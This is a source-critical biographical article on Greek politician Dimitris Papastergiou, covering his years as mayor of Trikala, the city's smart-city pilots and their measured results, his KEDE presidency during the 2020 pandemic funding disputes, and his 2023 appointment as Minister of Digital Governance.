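# Dimitris Papastergiou: from mayor of Trikala to Greek Minister of Digital Governance

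## Education, engineering work and election as mayor

Dimitris Papastergiou (born 1973) is a Greek electrical and computer engineer and politician. He was mayor of Trikala, a city in Thessaly in central Greece, from 2014 to 2023. In December 2019 the country's mayors chose him as president of the Central Union of Municipalities of Greece (KEDE), which represents the municipalities to the government. Since June 2023 he has been Minister of Digital Governance in the government of Kyriakos Mitsotakis.

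### Greek municipalities and their mayors

Greece has two tiers of elected local government, the 13 regions and the municipalities below them. There were 325 municipalities in 2014 and 332 in 2019. A municipality collects rubbish, lights the streets, looks after parks and school buildings, issues certificates, and runs nurseries and services for elderly people. Much of its money comes from the state budget, so a mayor with expensive plans has to fit them into the grant the state sets or find funds elsewhere.

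The mayor heads the administration and picks deputy mayors from among the councillors. The council votes on the budget and on local rules and charges. The municipality of Trikala has about 80,000 inhabitants and includes the city and the surrounding villages. Its official Greek name is Dimos Trikkaion, so some English biographies give Papastergiou's former post as "Mayor of Trikkaion".

Voters choose between lists, each headed by a candidate for mayor. The lists have local names, and a national party may back one without putting its own name on it. Newspapers then report which party backs a candidate. For example, Proto Thema's *see the 113 mayors who got elected in the first round of voting* (2014) lists the winner in Paleo Faliro, near Athens, as an independent supported by New Democracy, the centre-right party that Mitsotakis now leads. In the 2014 and 2019 elections, a candidate who won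 more than half of the votes in the first round became mayor. Otherwise, the top two candidates met in a run-off a week later. The rules changed before the next elections, in 2023.

### Engineer in Trikala

Most published accounts of Papastergiou's life before he became mayor come from one official biography. *Papastergiou Dimitris*, from the energy economists' association HAEE, reproduces it in full, and Deutsche Telekom's 2025 speaker page, *Dimitris Papastergiou*, repeats it almost word for word. A second text, written in the first person, circulated while he was mayor, and versions of it appear in Thessaloniki Summit's *Papastergiou Dimitris* and a profile on rgc.gr. Presumably he or his office supplied both texts, so agreement among the pages that copy them is not independent confirmation. His schooling, his business and his years on the council all rest on his own account, but journalists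 and researchers reported separately on his time as mayor.

According to his official biography, Papastergiou attended the Polycladic Lyceum of Trikala, a type of upper secondary school that taught both general and technical subjects. He then graduated from the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering of the National Technical University of Athens, the country's oldest engineering university. The biography credits the university's Multimedia Laboratory with strengthening his ties to the internet, but doesn't date his studies or describe what he did in the laboratory. He took journalism courses at the same time, which fits with the first-person text, where he says he chose engineering out of a love of "electronics, programming and broadcasting".

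He combined the two interests in 2001, when he and a group of colleagues built 3kala.gr, a website for the prefecture of Trikala, then the administrative district around the city. (The digit stands for the syllable "tri".) The official biography describes it as the prefecture's first integrated website, but this is hard to judge because the claim comes only from the people who built it.

From 2002 he practised as an engineer in his home city, where he designed and built electrical and mechanical installations for private clients and wrote software. In 2007 he moved into renewable energy, and the biography credits him with more than 300 private projects. Thessaloniki Summit mentions "several energy projects, in the private sector", which is compatible with that figure. If he built the 300 between 2007 and his election in 2014, he finished about one every eight or nine days, which suggests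 small installations rather than power plants. But neither text gives the size, type or location of any project, so the number shows at most that he ran a busy local practice.

### On the council, and the years after 2010

Papastergiou won a seat on the city council in 2002 and kept it in 2006. He writes that he has been active in local government "since the age of 29", which fits, since he turned 29 in November 2002, a few weeks after the election. His father, Konstantinos, was first elected mayor of Trikala in 1975 and held the office for 16 years, according to Papastergiou's own text in Thessalia TV's *Δημήτρης Παπαστεργίου*.

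The biographies give little detail about his work as a councillor. They do not name the list he sat on, state whether he was in the majority or the opposition, or mention any committee or portfolio. This gap matters for judging his later record because his first term on the council included 2004, when Trikala received its first national recognition for technology.

The official biography then goes from the election of 2006 to that of 2014. The council elected in 2006 served until the end of 2010, when a national reform introduced new and mostly larger municipalities. The biography leaves unclear whether he ran in the 2010 election and lost, or did not run. In the first-person text, he writes that he took part in municipal projects from his thirtieth year on "from various offices", but he names no office for the four years after 2010. His energy business, which he started in 2007, probably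 took up much of this time, though that is a guess from the order of events.

The date of Papastergiou's candidacy announcement is firmer. In the text that Thessalia TV reprinted, he recalls announcing his run for mayor, together with his team, in December 2013, about five months before the vote.

### The city he took over

Trikala was known for technology before Papastergiou became mayor. In 2004 the Greek economics ministry declared it the country's first digital city, according to *Trikala, Greece’s first smart city, offers cause for optimism*, a summary of a *Guardian* article by the Greek research group URENIO. The municipality also already had a development company, e-trikala, which would run many of its technology projects. Earlier administrations therefore deserve some of the credit for "the creation of a smart city", which Papastergiou lists among his milestones on rgc.gr. (A smart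 city uses sensors, networks and software to run services such as parking and lighting.) How much he added depends on the trials that followed.

According to URENIO, he also inherited a debt of €45 million in 2014 and had no budget for his technological plans. The debt was roughly €560 per inhabitant in a municipality of about 80,000 people. The figure is best treated as an order of magnitude, since URENIO took it from a newspaper article and does not separate bank loans from unpaid bills. URENIO also does not compare the debt with the municipality's yearly income, which would better show how heavy it was.

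Youth unemployment in Greece reached 50% in 2013, and about 420,000 people, mostly young graduates, left the country in the decade after the 2008 crash. URENIO lists this loss of educated young people among Trikala's biggest problems. It helps explain why Papastergiou made technology a high priority even though the municipality had no money. The municipality hoped that outside funding for technology projects would also bring jobs for young people.

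### The election of 2014

Papastergiou led a list called "Restart Now". The first round took place on 18 May 2014, the date given in the Interior Ministry's circular on the vote, *Εγκύκλιος υπ’ αριθμ. 14 για τη διενέργεια των εκλογών* (Υπουργείο Εσωτερικών, 2014).

He did not win in the first round. None of the biographies mentions this, but it follows from the national statistics. Σκολαρίκος (2014), in *Οι Δημοτικές και Περιφερειακές Εκλογές 2014 σε αριθμούς*, a report for ΕΕΤΑΑ, the Greek agency for local development and local government, counted the winners by round and by size of municipality. Eight candidates won in the first round in municipalities with 60,001 to 100,000 inhabitants, the class that includes Trikala. The report also counted eight mayors in this class who had won in 2010 and won again in the first round of 2014, so all the first-round winners were sitting mayors. Papastergiou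 was new to the post, so he must have won in the run-off.

In Thessaly, 21 of the 25 municipalities needed a run-off. Nearly six lists competed on average in municipalities of Trikala's size, which makes an absolute majority hard to reach. Papastergiou may not have led after the first round. In 13 municipalities of that size, the runner-up overtook the leader in the run-off. Σκολαρίκος does not name them, so Trikala may be among the 13.

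The biographies and ΕΕΤΑΑ's statistics do not include his share of the vote in either round or the names of his opponents, which are in the Interior Ministry's results for the individual municipality. "Restart Now" was a local list, though it is described as a "political party" on rgc.gr and as a "political combination" in the Thessaloniki Summit version of his biography, a literal translation of the ordinary Greek word for an electoral list. The biographies do not mention party support, and his place in a New Democracy government nine years later does not show who backed him in 2014.

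His victory was part of a very large turnover of mayors across Greece. Of the 210 mayors who won in the second round, 165 had not been mayors in the previous term, and over both rounds newcomers took about two thirds of all town halls. According to Σκολαρίκος, 87 sitting mayors did not stand again, which accounts for some of the turnover, and of the 238 who did, 112 (47%) kept their posts. The national figures do not show how much of the result in Trikala was a verdict on Papastergiou's programme and how much reflected the mood of that year.

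### Re-election in 2019

His second election is easier to interpret because he now had a record as mayor. A few months before the vote, he confirmed he was standing again in an interview, TheMayor.eu's *We enjoy developing and adopting new ideas with creativity and technology*. The municipality reposted it on 23 February in Δήμος Τρικκαίων's *Συνέντευξη Παπαστεργίου στην ιστοσελίδα για Ευρωπαίους Δημάρχους* (2019). Most of the interview is about technology, but he also pointed to the reception of migrants, care for elderly and poor people, anti-smoking campaigns, and a Christmas theme park that he said brought more than a million visitors a year.

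He won in the first round on 26 May 2019 with 57.05% of the vote, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι εκλογές στους Δήμους* (2019), published the next day with information from the Greek national news agency. This is the best independent evidence for any of his elections. The final share may differ slightly, because the report does not state how much of the Trikala count was complete, though it does for several other municipalities. It does not name his opponents in Trikala or any party backing him. Athens Mayors Summit's *Dimitris Papastergiou*, a version of the first-person text from January 2023, says he led "Restart Now" in 2019 as well as in 2014.

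An outright win was unusual for a municipality of this size. ΕΕΤΑΑ's *Δημοτικές Εκλογές 2019* (2019) uses the Interior Ministry's results and allows a comparison with the earlier election.

| Mayors who won in the first round | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All Greece | 114 of 325 | 103 of 332 |
| Thessaly | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Municipalities of 60,001 to 100,000 people | 8 of 44 | 4 of 34 |
| Papastergiou in Trikala | won in the run-off | won in the first round |

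Papastergiou was one of the four in the third row. In Karditsa, another city in Thessaly, the leading candidate had 40.78% on the same evening and faced a run-off. Being in office helped, since 67 of the 103 first-round winners nationwide were sitting mayors. But incumbents also stood in many of the municipalities that went to a second round, and in 52 municipalities they trailed a challenger who had not been mayor. Papastergiou's first-round majority is therefore fair evidence that he was popular in Trikala after five years, though it does not show which of his policies voters were rewarding.

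The size of the majority mattered more in 2019 than it would have before. Under that year's rules, lists received council seats in proportion to their first-round votes, while the mayor still needed half of the votes plus one (Tsakatika, 2024, *Regional and local elections in Greece, 8 October 2023*). A mayor who narrowly won a run-off could therefore have only a minority of the council on his own list. In 2014 a municipality of Trikala's size had 41 councillors. If that number still applied, 57.05% would have given "Restart Now" about 23 of them, enough for Papastergiou to pass a budget without other lists' votes.

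## What the technology projects in Trikala achieved

Most of the projects that made Papastergiou known outside Trikala were pilots, often with outside funding. They tested a technology for a limited time before any decision to keep it. Driverless minibuses, a medicine drone and delivery robots brought reporters to the city, but there is no sign that any became a permanent service. The lasting changes were more ordinary, such as a complaints line, LED street lamps and parking controls. A pilot can be worthwhile if the city learned something or kept useful equipment, but a permanent service should have made something quicker, cheaper or easier for residents.

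### The driverless minibuses

The plan for driverless minibuses came before Papastergiou's election. On 6 May 2014, twelve days before the first round, Protothema's *Buses without drivers in Trikala from 2015* reported that six of them would run in the city for six months. His administration then had to find the road space and make the trial work.

The trial was part of CityMobil2, a four-year research project that the European Union co-financed. Two fleets of six vehicles served all the participating cities, according to *Removing obstacles in automated transport's road* from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. In Trikala the main partners were the municipality, its development company e-trikala, the French manufacturer Robosoft, the transport ministry and the Institute of Communication and Computer Systems (ICCS), a research institute in Athens. Odisseas Raptis, the head of e-trikala,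 told the Associated Press that other cities had offered "relatively restricted urban areas", whereas Trikala offered its centre (Gatopoulos, 2015, *Greek town glimpses mass transit future*).

The buses travelled at no more than 20 km/h around a 2.4 km loop with nine stops. Cat's eyes lined their lane, but it had no barrier, and the route crossed ordinary traffic. GPS, lasers and cameras guided each bus and sent live data to a control centre, where a driver watched and could override the system or stop the bus. Traffic lights along the route gave the buses priority.

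*What influences the decision to use automated public transport?* (Madigan, Louw and colleagues, 2017) reports that the driverless buses always carried an operator who could take over, for legal and safety reasons. *Implementing Automated Vehicles in Urban Public Transportation*, a 2018 ICCS presentation by Antonakopoulou, also lists operators both on board and in the control centre. The project's coordinator, Adriano Alessandrini, nevertheless contrasted Greece, where a special law allowed "a fully automated bus", with France, where someone had to be on board. The trial therefore did not show that a bus could run without staff, which is how a transport company would hope to save money.

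Published accounts date the start of Trikala's driverless bus project anywhere from August to November 2015, but most are consistent with testing from September and regular service for a little under four months from November. XpatAthens' *Trikala Is First Of Five European Cities To Launch Driverless Bus* reports that a bus ran empty until 17 September and took passengers from the next day. On 8 October Gatopoulos found the buses running without passengers while the city waited for a faster fibre-optic network; it is unclear whether passenger trips had stopped or not yet begun. ICCS's *Demonstration of public transport automated vehicles, WITHOUT DRIVER* dates the official opening to 10 November. *Workshop on automation pilots on public roads in Europe* (Amditis, 2016), a presentation on behalf of the transport ministry, dates daily operation from November 2015 to the end of February 2016.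 The August date comes from e-trikala's entry in Interreg Europe's *E-mobility and autonomous driving* (2022) and may refer to preparations.

The fleet had six minibuses, according to Amditis and to Madigan and colleagues, although the same entry mentions only one. Only four were in the city in early October, according to Euronews' *Tiny automated bus experiment begins in Greece* (2015). Four were available at the opening, and two ran at any one time.

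Over the whole trial, the buses made 1,490 trips, covered 3,580 km and carried 12,138 passengers. Each trip was one loop and carried about eight passengers on average, in vehicles with room for about ten. If all the trips fell within the regular service, the buses carried roughly 108 passengers a day. The passenger total must count rides, although Interreg Europe describes it as "citizens". Passengers surveyed by Madigan and colleagues had ridden 2.2 times on average, which would suggest about 5,500 different people. The rides were free, so the figures are weak evidence of what people would pay for.

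There is less evidence on incidents. Antonakopoulou called the demonstration a success on safety, but her presentation gives no count of collisions, emergency stops or operator interventions. Amditis listed "road users rarely behave as expected" among the lessons. Without a record of how often staff had to step in, the trial can't support a strong claim about how safe the automated driving was.

Passengers rated the bus service 4.29 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.95 for comfort, and 48% considered it safer than a conventional bus, according to survey results that the municipality's press office released through tameteora.gr. However, 39% of respondents worried about the lack of staff on evening services, and 29% preferred partial automation, compared with 13% who preferred full automation.

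Madigan and colleagues analysed 315 questionnaires, handed out by E-trikala's staff and open only to people who had already ridden the buses. Enjoyment strongly affected whether riders intended to use the buses again, which is encouraging for a demonstration but less so for a commuter service, since novelty wears off. *Public Attitudes Towards Autonomous Mini Buses Operating In Real Conditions* (2017) covered a wider group of 519 adult residents and 200 passengers, and found that regular users were younger people with experience of automated driving systems.

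The trial had a clearer effect on Greek law. According to Amditis, a new law changed the Traffic Code so that driverless urban buses could run on open public roads for research, testing and demonstration. A ministerial decree added rules on traffic signals and the technical approval of vehicles. A city needed the consent of its council and the local police, a way to control and stop the vehicle remotely, and a recognised public research centre to assess safety. These changes cover trials, not a commercial bus service. The national authorities made them with help from ICCS, so Papastergiou can claim only part of the credit.

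The city kept the fibre-optic cable. The Guardian's *Inside Greece's first smart city* (2018) reports that it also turned the bus lane, which had replaced 80 parking spaces, into permanent bicycle paths despite complaints from some drivers. Papastergiou told the newspaper that the buses had mainly served to convince residents that change was coming and that they would have to adapt. The evidence supports this modest claim better than it supports any claim about transport.

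### From AVINT to delivery robots

AVINT, the follow-up project, was supposed to move from demonstration to regular use. In 2018, Antonakopoulou described it as a three-year, nationally funded project with three partners and a €1 million budget. The partners planned to buy two vehicles and test them for six months on a line linking the centre with the university and the intercity bus station. Corfupress.com reported the same year that the intention was to add driverless buses permanently once the city had found the money.

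Antonakopoulou, Vlahogianni and colleagues (2023) report in *A Research Approach for Studying the A Priori Acceptance* that the AVINT pilot took place. They also collected 720 questionnaires on whether passengers would choose an automated minibus over a conventional one. Only 22% of respondents were interested in the new service. The automated minibus would take about twice as long as the existing one, averaging 12 km/h instead of 25 km/h. They forecast that around 20% of existing passengers would switch, but the analysis seems to use only the answers of the interested 22%, so the forecast is probably too high for passengers in general.

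Antonakopoulou and colleagues also found that two automated buses on the line to the bus station could take in more money than they cost. That scenario assumes 200 passengers a day, half of the existing demand, because no other line runs to the station. The survey suggested that well under half would switch, so the case for a permanent line was weak even on the project's own numbers. About eight years after CityMobil2, ICCS's *Autonomous Vehicles and the SHOW pilot at Trikala* announced another trial, with two automated minivans on the outskirts.

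Trikala tested delivering medicine by drone as part of HARMONY, an EU-funded project on urban transport. The municipality and e-trikala ran the trial with the local pharmacists' association, using a Greek-built drone. The first flight carried medicine to Leptokarya, a village about 3 km away, according to CORDIS's *Central Greek city Trikala tests drone drug delivery to remote area*. The plan was for three months of flights to Leptokarya and two other villages, 6 and 8 km from the city. Papastergiou said the next step could be to carry medicines in an emergency.

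By the end of the pilot, the drone had flown 170 km in 632 minutes, according to *HARMONY drone pilot comes to a close in Trikala* by CIVITAS, an EU network for urban transport. Given the distances to the villages, that is between 11 and 28 return trips. CIVITAS also gives an average speed of 10 metres per second, at which 170 km would take less than five hours rather than ten and a half. The speed is presumably for cruising only, while the total time includes everything from take-off to landing.

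The drone flew automatically, but each flight needed a lot of people on the ground. An official from the civil aviation authority attended every test, and the organisers cleared roads and other areas under the flight path. They concluded that a regular service would need permanent landing sites outside residential areas and better radio links. The published results do not show that the drone was cheaper or faster than a car making the 3 km trip. No further flights were scheduled, and the project left the city with data for its transport plan.

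The delivery robots came at the end of Papastergiou's time as mayor. In January 2023 ot.gr reported that e-trikala, ICCS and the University of Geneva were testing them within SHOW, the EU project that also covered the later minivans. The robots, from the Italian firm YAPE, first carried children's letters to Father Christmas at the city's Christmas theme park. They were then due to carry post and small packages to shops along a pedestrian street. That test was still only planned, so the report is not evidence that the robots worked as a delivery service.

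### The control room and everyday services

The municipality launched its "Smart Trikala" programme in June 2017, with a control room at the entrance to the city hall. Nine screens showed parking spaces, traffic lights, water pipes, rubbish trucks and the monthly budget. The most informative account is *Experimenting with Data and IoT in the urban space*, a 2018 presentation by Anthopoulos, an academic who was also the mayor's special adviser. He conceded that residents had long heard about "smart solutions" without getting results, and said this was why the control room was put where people could see it.

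The complaints system probably helped residents most. People could report a problem by telephone, on the web or through an app, and staff logged it and passed it on. Anthopoulos counted 4,590 requests in 2016 and 4,854 in 2017. The municipality solved 71% of them over the two years, and 60% took less than ten days. In 2018 the municipality told The Guardian that the average time had fallen from a month to eight days. The claim that the system settled complaints within 48 hours fits neither set of figures, and no measurement supports it. All these numbers come from the municipality, but they show 29% of requests unsolved, so the system doesn't look invented for publicity.

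The Guardian also quoted Sonia Sofou, who worked in the control room, as saying, "Now you don't need to know a politician to get something done." She said residents used to call the deputy mayor about a broken street lamp. Such problems were common, as 57% of the requests in 2016 and 2017 were about lights. A public log of requests makes favouritism harder, which supports her claim, but she was a municipal employee, and nobody measured how many favours people asked for before or after the change.

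The most precise figure is for street lighting, where the Guardian reported that an experiment with sensor-equipped lamps cut electricity use by 70%. Anthopoulos's presentation gives a similar saving of 73%, comparing an old sodium lamp that used 287.5 watts with its 76.7-watt LED replacement. This saving is per lamp, and the effect on the city's lighting bill would depend on how many lamps the municipality replaced.

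The new lamp used 30% of the old one's power, but it also gave less light, about 8,900 lumens compared with 23,600. Per unit of light, the LED used only about 29% less electricity, so most of the saving came from lighting the street less brightly. That may have been sensible, because LEDs direct light better and the old lamps may have been stronger than necessary.

The municipality put sensors under some parking spaces. From July 2017 to February 2018, they recorded 17,074 parking sessions, with an average stay of 4.3 hours and about 90% of the spaces full during the day. These data show that parking was scarce, but not whether drivers found spaces faster. *Trikala launches smart parking system with social and environmental impact* (Giaume, 2025) reports 21,000 active users for a later payment app, along with 32% less congestion and 50% better availability of spaces. The article, written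 for the EU's Urban Mobility Observatory, does not explain who measured congestion or how. It appeared two years after Papastergiou left, so the results are at least partly his successor's.

Smaller projects included a machine that printed birth and residence certificates for people with a suitable card, and robotics kits that e-trikala paid for in the city's 120 public schools. Anthopoulos credits vehicle tracking with fuel savings of more than 30% across 30 municipal vehicles, but again does not explain how the savings were measured.

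The 5G network is one example of a trial presented as a service. Protothema's headline was *Trikala becomes first 5G city in Greece*, but the agreement it reported, between e-trikala and the state secretariat for telecommunications, was for the free installation of a pilot network and a four-month trial. *The digital transformation of the mobility systems and services in Trikala, Greece* (Kalliaras, Gorgogetas and colleagues, 2021) described the city as "5G-ready", which is a weaker claim than having 5G.

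A larger smart-city project followed near the end of Papastergiou's term as mayor. The finance ministry approved it for EU recovery money on 8 November 2022, according to the funding decision. It covers systems for transport, health, energy, water, waste and civil protection. The European Commission lists a total budget of €6.93 million, of which €5.59 million comes from the recovery fund. The difference equals Greece's 24% value-added tax, so the EU appears to be paying the whole cost before tax.

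The project was scheduled to run from 30 June 2023 to 30 December 2025, according to Greece 2.0, the website of the national recovery plan. The municipality was to carry it out, and the Ministry of Digital Governance was responsible for it. Papastergiou had become head of that ministry a few days before the start date, so he had moved from receiving such projects as mayor to supervising them as minister. The finance ministry amended the decision to include the project around the time it was due to end (Υπουργείο Εθνικής Οικονομίας και Οικονομικών's *1η τροποποίηση απόφασης ένταξης του Έργου «ΔΗΜΟΣ ΤΡΙΚΚΑΙΩΝ»* (2026)). The project's results reflect on the current administration more than on his record as mayor.

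### Outside money and the municipal debt

The case for Papastergiou's approach is that an indebted city could get new equipment almost free. The EU and the Greek state paid for trials, and companies got a place to test their products. Pantoleon Skayannis, a professor at the University of Thessaly who studies innovation, told The Guardian that the projects "might not be Nasa technology" but helped residents get used to computers and the internet. The case is fairly convincing for the complaints system and the lamps, which dealt with ordinary problems. The municipality's figures, though unaudited, show improvements that residents would have noticed.

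The claim that the projects reduced the city's debt is weaker. The Guardian credited EU projects and tests hosted by the city with cutting Trikala's €45 million debt by €20 million by September 2018. The debt may well have fallen by that much, but the explanation is doubtful. A grant for driverless buses has to be spent on them, so it can't normally repay an old loan. Outside funding could have saved the municipality some money, but €20 million is far more than the known budgets of these trials would suggest.

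It is unclear how much debt remained when he left in 2023, and the figure would have to come from the municipality's accounts. In October 2026 Apostolis Pappas, the councillor responsible for municipal communications, wrote that the municipality had not borrowed "a single euro" in "all these years" (Παππάς (2026), in *Έργα και ημέραι του Δήμου Τρικκαίων*). He did not specify which years. Even if they include Papastergiou's time as mayor, the absence of new loans does not establish how much of the old debt the city had paid off.

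### The criticism over squares and bridges

An opinion article on the local news site TrikalaNews, *Ο Παπαστεργίου ζητά εμπιστοσύνη και τα Τρίκαλα θυμούνται* (13 July 2026), argues that the pilots built an image while the real city accumulated problems. The article accepts that the trials took place but questions what they left for residents. It points to roads that crews dug up repeatedly, an unpopular central square, another square in a bad state and two bridges over the river Lithaios that were missing for years. It concedes that Papastergiou is not personally to blame for every present delay or for the current administration's mistakes.

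The squares are the best-documented part of this complaint. On 28 February 2022 Papastergiou signed a single contract to rebuild the central square, the nearby National Resistance Square (which residents call Kitrilaki) and the riverbank between them. The municipality announced €3 million from the regional development programme. When work began on the central square that August, the municipality promised that Kitrilaki would follow immediately. Four years later Kitrilaki had not been rebuilt, and the council's agenda for 24 September 2026 included a proposal to terminate the contract (TrikalaNews's *Αξίζουν τελικά στους Τρικαλινούς μισά έργα;* (2026)). The agenda also included a sixth extension for the bridges and a seventh for other urban works.

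The central square opened in late September 2026. TrikalaNews's *Πλατεία Τρικάλων: Ο Δήμαρχος που έβαλε τάξη* (2026) credited the current mayor, Nikos Sakkas, with finishing a project he had inherited. In response to the wider criticism, Pappas admitted delays and said many of the complaints about the square were justified, but argued that the municipality was least at fault.

These delays are real, but it does not follow that the pilots caused them. The squares had their own outside funding, and research grants for buses and drones could not have paid for paving. A more plausible criticism is that the pilots could have taken up the time of municipal engineers and the mayor, but this is much harder to check. Papastergiou is answerable for the contract he signed and the timetable his administration announced. But he left about 16 months after signing it, and the current administration has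 had the project for more than three years. According to the council's agenda, the work had become objectively impossible to continue for reasons that were not the contractor's fault. The agenda does not name the obstacle, so it is not yet possible to say which administration should have dealt with it.

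## From the municipalities' union to the cabinet

Papastergiou's work for KEDE, the municipalities' union, brought him into regular contact with ministers. From December 2019 he negotiated with the government on behalf of all Greek municipalities. Three and a half years later he joined the government as Minister of Digital Governance.

### How KEDE works

Every municipality must belong to one of 13 regional unions, which together make up KEDE. The 2011 presidential decree on the unions lists their purposes, including research on local government, training for municipal staff and cooperation with similar bodies abroad. KEDE's main political function, which the decree covers in one sentence, is to give its views on bills that concern municipalities. Ministers can ignore those views, so its president's influence depends on persuasion and on how many mayors support him.

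The government also has some power over KEDE. The interior minister supervises it, and part of its income is a percentage of the state grants to municipalities. The interior and finance ministers jointly set that percentage, so a KEDE president who presses for more money is dealing with ministers who also control part of the union's own income.

Mayors elect KEDE's president less directly than Papastergiou suggests in his biography for the Thessaloniki Summit, where he writes that the mayors of Greece elected him. According to an Interior Ministry circular of January 2024, KEDE's general assembly consists of all 332 mayors, 178 councillors sent by the regional unions, and a few former board members. The assembly elects a board of 19 mayors and 12 councillors. Candidates can run alone but mostly run on lists, which win seats roughly in proportion to their votes.

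The board then elects the president from its members by secret ballot. In the first two rounds a candidate needs an absolute majority of those present, which means 16 votes if all 31 attend. In the third round the candidate with the most votes wins. A list with 16 seats can therefore elect its own candidate, while a smaller one needs allies. The government had changed the rules a few days before the circular, so some of the numbers may have been different in 2019.

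### The election of December 2019

Papastergiou had joined the board of KEDE, the municipalities' union, in 2014, the year he became mayor, according to Deutsche Telekom's speaker page. He also chaired its committee on development and innovation, according to a biography published by IOBE, a Greek economic research institute. The post suited him, as Trikala was testing driverless buses.

The presidency was open because Giorgos Patoulis, who had held it since 2014, had left his post as mayor of Marousi, near Athens, to become governor of the Attica region in September 2019. Patoulis belonged to New Democracy, which had returned to national government that July.

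The biographies give the month of Papastergiou's election, but not the number of votes, his rivals or the lists they stood on. It is therefore unclear whether he won as New Democracy's candidate or with wider support, and his predecessor's party is not enough to tell.

### Money during the pandemic

He had been president for about three months when COVID-19 reached Greece. Municipalities had to look after people who could not leave home while losing income because shops closed and the state suspended some local charges.

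On 30 March 2020, Papastergiou wrote a letter to a government minister with at least 16 numbered points. He asked for extra cars to serve vulnerable people, particularly outside the big cities, and for the state to rent hotels for the homeless. His most expensive request was probably to suspend municipal loan instalments for six months and extend the loans by the same period without additional interest. This would have been a real relief for an indebted city such as Trikala.

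He wrote politely and praised the minister's "significant contribution" to handling the crisis, but he was asking "again" for help, so at least some of the problems had reached the minister before.

The government first promised to count the losses. The Paros newspaper Parianos Typos reported that the deputy interior minister wanted figures for lost income up to May before asking the finance ministry for a specific sum. A wider plan for the municipalities' extra costs would follow. This was defensible, since nobody knew in the spring how large the losses would be, but municipalities that were short of cash still needed money to pay their bills.

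Opposition MPs wanted faster action. In a parliamentary question of 6 April, *Επιστροφή του 25% των παρακρατούμενων πόρων (ΚΑΠ) και άλλα επείγοντα μέτρα* (Βουλή των Ελλήνων, 2020), they asked the interior minister to return money the state was withholding from municipal grants. On 4 May Evangelia Liakouli, an MP for Larissa from the centre-left Movement for Change, wrote that many local officials criticised the government for keeping none of its promises of emergency funding.

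KEDE's main demand was at least two extra instalments of the regular state grant, or €220 million, according to an opinion article by Iasonas Apostolakis on the local news site myvolos.net. The government had paid €75 million by then, about a third of the amount requested. Apostolakis wrote that the income municipalities collect through electricity bills had fallen by as much as half or more, and predicted that several would risk bankruptcy if nothing changed by the end of 2020.

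The interior minister, Takis Theodorikakos, later told a meeting of KEDE's board that he expected approval for a second instalment of €60 million, Parianos Typos reported. He said a third instalment would depend on data for each municipality. In November the Movement for Change mocked him for presenting €60 million for municipalities and regions, probably the same money, as generous.

In November, a ministerial decision, Υπουργείο Εσωτερικών's *Έκτακτη επιχορήγηση των Δήμων της Χώρας συνολικού ποσού ύψους 50.000.000,00€* (2020), gave municipalities an emergency grant of €50 million for needs caused by the pandemic. A second decision, Υπουργείο Εσωτερικών's *Συμπληρωματική κατανομή ποσού 85.000.000,00 € από τους Κεντρικούς Αυτοτελείς Πόρους έτους 2020* (2020), added €85 million in December for running costs.

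If these sums do not overlap with the earlier €75 million, municipalities received about €210 million in 2020, close to what KEDE had asked for. This is the most favourable count. The €85 million came from the fund for ordinary municipal grants, so it may not have been extra money for the pandemic. Without it, the total is €125 million, or 57% of the request. KEDE had also asked for immediate help, but most of the €210 million arrived in the last six weeks of the year.

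Money was still a worry inside the union in November. Giannis Mouratoglou, a deputy mayor of Edessa who chaired KEDE's finance committee, told colleagues that the period was especially dangerous for both health and municipal finances. He cited a European survey that estimated the financial pressure on British local authorities at £9.6 billion to £12.8 billion for 2020/21. The comparison supported KEDE's argument that bad management in Greece had not caused the losses.

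It is unclear whether other mayors thought Papastergiou pressed the government hard enough. Liakouli, an opposition MP, reported that local officials were angry at the government rather than at him. This is weak evidence that they were satisfied with their president, because an opposition MP had more to gain from attacking ministers. But KEDE requested almost three times what the government had paid at that point, so he was not simply asking for what ministers already wanted to give. He seems to have combined large demands with friendly language, and the municipalities got a good part of the money late.

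### New laws, European funds and digital tools

The job also involved influencing bills before they reached parliament. According to ΚΕΔΕ's press release *KEΔΕ και ΕΕΤΑΑ ενώνουν τις δυνάμεις τους, για το ΕΣΠΑ* (11 June 2020), Papastergiou told the board that the union was "present in every bill" with its proposals. He did not say how many of those proposals ministers had accepted.

The bill that mattered most to mayors in 2020 was on "multi-level governance", the division of duties between the state, the regions and the municipalities. Municipalities would have to pay for any new duty that came without funding, so mayors had good reason to agree on a position early. KEDE held a series of conferences with the regional unions, partly online because of the pandemic.

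The eighth conference, with Central Macedonia, took place on 3 December 2020 and had 67 participants, according to KEDE's press release. The regional union's assembly has 200 members, so at most about a third of them took part. Papastergiou argued that adopting local government's proposals would benefit the country, not only the municipalities. The conferences let local officials speak before the government had finished the text, but they do not show how much he changed it.

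He put a lot of work into EU funding. The June press release announced that KEDE and ΕΕΤΑΑ, the agency for local development, would jointly prepare for the 2021–2027 EU funding period. In August he called a meeting of KEDE's executive committee and committee chairs to divide up the work on proposals for the EU's new Recovery Fund. According to KEDE, they had until mid-month. In his undated *President Address*, he wrote that the union was fighting for a larger part in both programmes and for control over the projects.

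This repeated Trikala's reliance on outside funds on a national scale. Some recovery money reached municipalities, including Trikala, but it is unclear how much of this was due to KEDE, because the government had recovery funds to spend and would have needed local projects anyway.

There is less evidence on digital services. In his address, he mentioned that KEDE was developing digital tools to modernise local government, but he didn't name any or say how many municipalities used them. This suggests that technology remained a priority for him at KEDE, but doesn't show that he digitised Greek municipalities.

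### The appointment of June 2023

New Democracy came first in the election of 21 May 2023 but did not win a majority. A caretaker cabinet governed until a second election on 25 June, when the party won 158 of the 300 seats. Mitsotakis's new cabinet, announced the next day, included Papastergiou as Minister of Digital Governance. He took the oath on 27 June.

Papastergiou formally took over from Sokratis Katsikas, an academic who had run the ministry for about a month in the caretaker cabinet. His political predecessor was Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the minister from 2019 until May 2023, who moved to the education ministry. The state had opened gov.gr, its single website for digital public services, under Pierrakakis in 2020, so Papastergiou inherited a working system and had Pierrakakis's reputation to live up to.

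Papastergiou was a qualified choice because he was an engineer who had written software, had run a city with a reputation for technology, and knew the country's mayors. Knowing the mayors was useful because municipalities issue many of the certificates and run many of the services that a digital ministry tries to put online. The prime minister may also have had political reasons for choosing him, such as helping the party in Thessaly, where he was a popular mayor.

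In 2020, KEDE asked for far more money than ministers had offered, so that year's events give little reason to suspect that Papastergiou's post was a reward for being easy on the government as the union's president. They do not rule it out, because the government had three more years to judge him.

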